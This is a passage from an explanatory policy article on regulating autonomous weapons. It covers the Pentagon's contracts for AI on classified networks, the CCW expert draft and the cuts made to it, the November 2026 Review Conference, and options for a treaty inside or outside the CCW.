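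By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW reported that the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about limits in these contracts. So the public cannot tell whether any of the other seven companies kept a restriction on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that objects, because it has eight to choose from.

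### What Congress has put into law

Congress has been most specific about nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states as American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not rule out AI in early warning and planning, and it carries no penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues, that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

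Neither text covers conventional weapons. The main American rule for those is still a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The government told Anthropic that the law, not a company, should set the limits. Meanwhile, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to narrow a draft of new law.

### The draft text and the September cuts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and finished early on 5 September 2026.

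Their draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective. The second would permit the rest under conditions, above all "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means that the amount of control depends on the weapon and where an army uses it.

On its own the phrase is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but paragraph 36 of the draft explained what it involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, lists the main parts:

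- a "responsible chain of command" that can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the type of target, the area, the time, the scale and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission
- a way to switch the weapon off or neutralise it

During that final week the experts cut several things from the draft. According to Human Rights Watch, they removed:

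- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to international law other than the laws of war, which had left room for human rights law
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, though it does not say which wanted which cut. The group still considered the final text a good enough basis for negotiations. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

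Some of the cuts matter in practice. A commander cannot recall a drone built without an antenna, so a treaty that covered only use would apply too late to prevent this. Predictability matters even more for a weapon that selects targets to achieve an effect, because the person who gives the order does not know which ones it will select.

### The November conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a Review Conference, where they could decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted talks on a binding agreement to begin before he leaves office at the end of the year.

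The proposal failed. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, ABC News reported. "Elaborate" can mean writing an agreement or going over its elements again, which is presumably why countries with opposite aims could all accept it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

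Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. Both countries develop such weapons and want fewer restrictions on developing them. They have also argued at these talks for years that a new treaty is unnecessary because the laws of war already apply to every weapon.

### Whether to have a treaty, and where

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues for starting negotiations at once. The campaign says that 130 countries favour a binding agreement, that autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield, and that states now have a text to start from. It thinks one year of negotiations would be enough. Delay also makes limits harder to agree on, because an army that has bought thousands of these weapons and trained its soldiers to use them will be less willing to accept limits than one still testing prototypes.

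Those who prefer existing law can reply that national policies fill in its details. These policies can include testing rules that 128 countries would never agree on, and governments can change them as the technology improves. If only some countries obeyed a treaty, jamming might make their drones useless while the enemy's kept working. This is a serious concern for countries near Russia. But governments can also weaken their own policies quickly. Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to bring all the Pentagon's existing guidance on AI into line with it, and no other country had a say.

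Existing law still does not settle how much legal judgement a commander may delegate to software, and governments that think the answer is obvious should be able to put it in writing without difficulty.

Supporters of a treaty could also avoid the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member may propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members (65) agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference that all states can attend. By September, 76 states supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, enough for a majority if they all accept this route.

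States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for further talks in New York on autonomous weapons. Its resolution 79/62 passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. When a similar resolution came before the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025, the United States also voted against it, but 156 countries still voted in favour.

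A treaty made this way could be stricter than anything Russia would sign. It might ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the CCW draft does not do. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross all want such a ban. But the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine ban. Supporters answer that the landmine ban still made mines disreputable and reduced their use. That was true for two decades, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because both sides in Ukraine are already using or testing them.

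A weaker agreement inside the CCW might do more good than a strict one elsewhere if it bound Russia and the United States, but after November there is little sign that either wants to be bound.

### How the draft would treat an order for an effect

The order to shut down the air defences in the valley is a good test of the draft, because the software's targets included a substation that also served a hospital. Paragraph 36, as it stood on 1 September, would require the commander to limit the type of target. If "the air defence network" counts as a type, the weapon may bomb the substation without anyone having thought about it. If the commander has to name kinds of object, the order must include "substations", and a legal adviser would have good reason to ask what else they supply.

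Diplomats seem to have had a list of targets in mind when they wrote the requirement that only a person can change a weapon's targets. If a weapon is not allowed to hit a substation and cuts the power line instead, it is unclear whether it has changed its target. The rule could cover weapons that seek an effect by requiring a person to approve in advance each kind of object they may strike.

Without the references to predictability, critics of such a weapon would have to rely on the laws of war alone. They could argue that a commander who does not know what the weapon will hit cannot judge whether the harm to civilians will be excessive. That argument is strong, but lawyers could already make it before the draft existed.

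The text deals with weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it mostly excludes decision-support software. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven system would not be covered because an officer approves each target. A government could therefore exempt an effects-seeking weapon from the treaty by adding a human approval step, even if the person giving approval knew little about the strike.

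Negotiators have reasons to keep decision-support software out of a treaty. Almost every modern headquarters uses software to help choose targets, and a treaty that covered all of it would lose many of its supporters. The officer who approves a strike also remains bound by the laws of war. A more modest change would count an approval as human intervention only if the officer could see why the software proposed the target and what was around it, and had time to refuse. States could then require the software to record what it showed the officer and for how long, so that investigators could examine the record after a strike like the one on the school in Minab.
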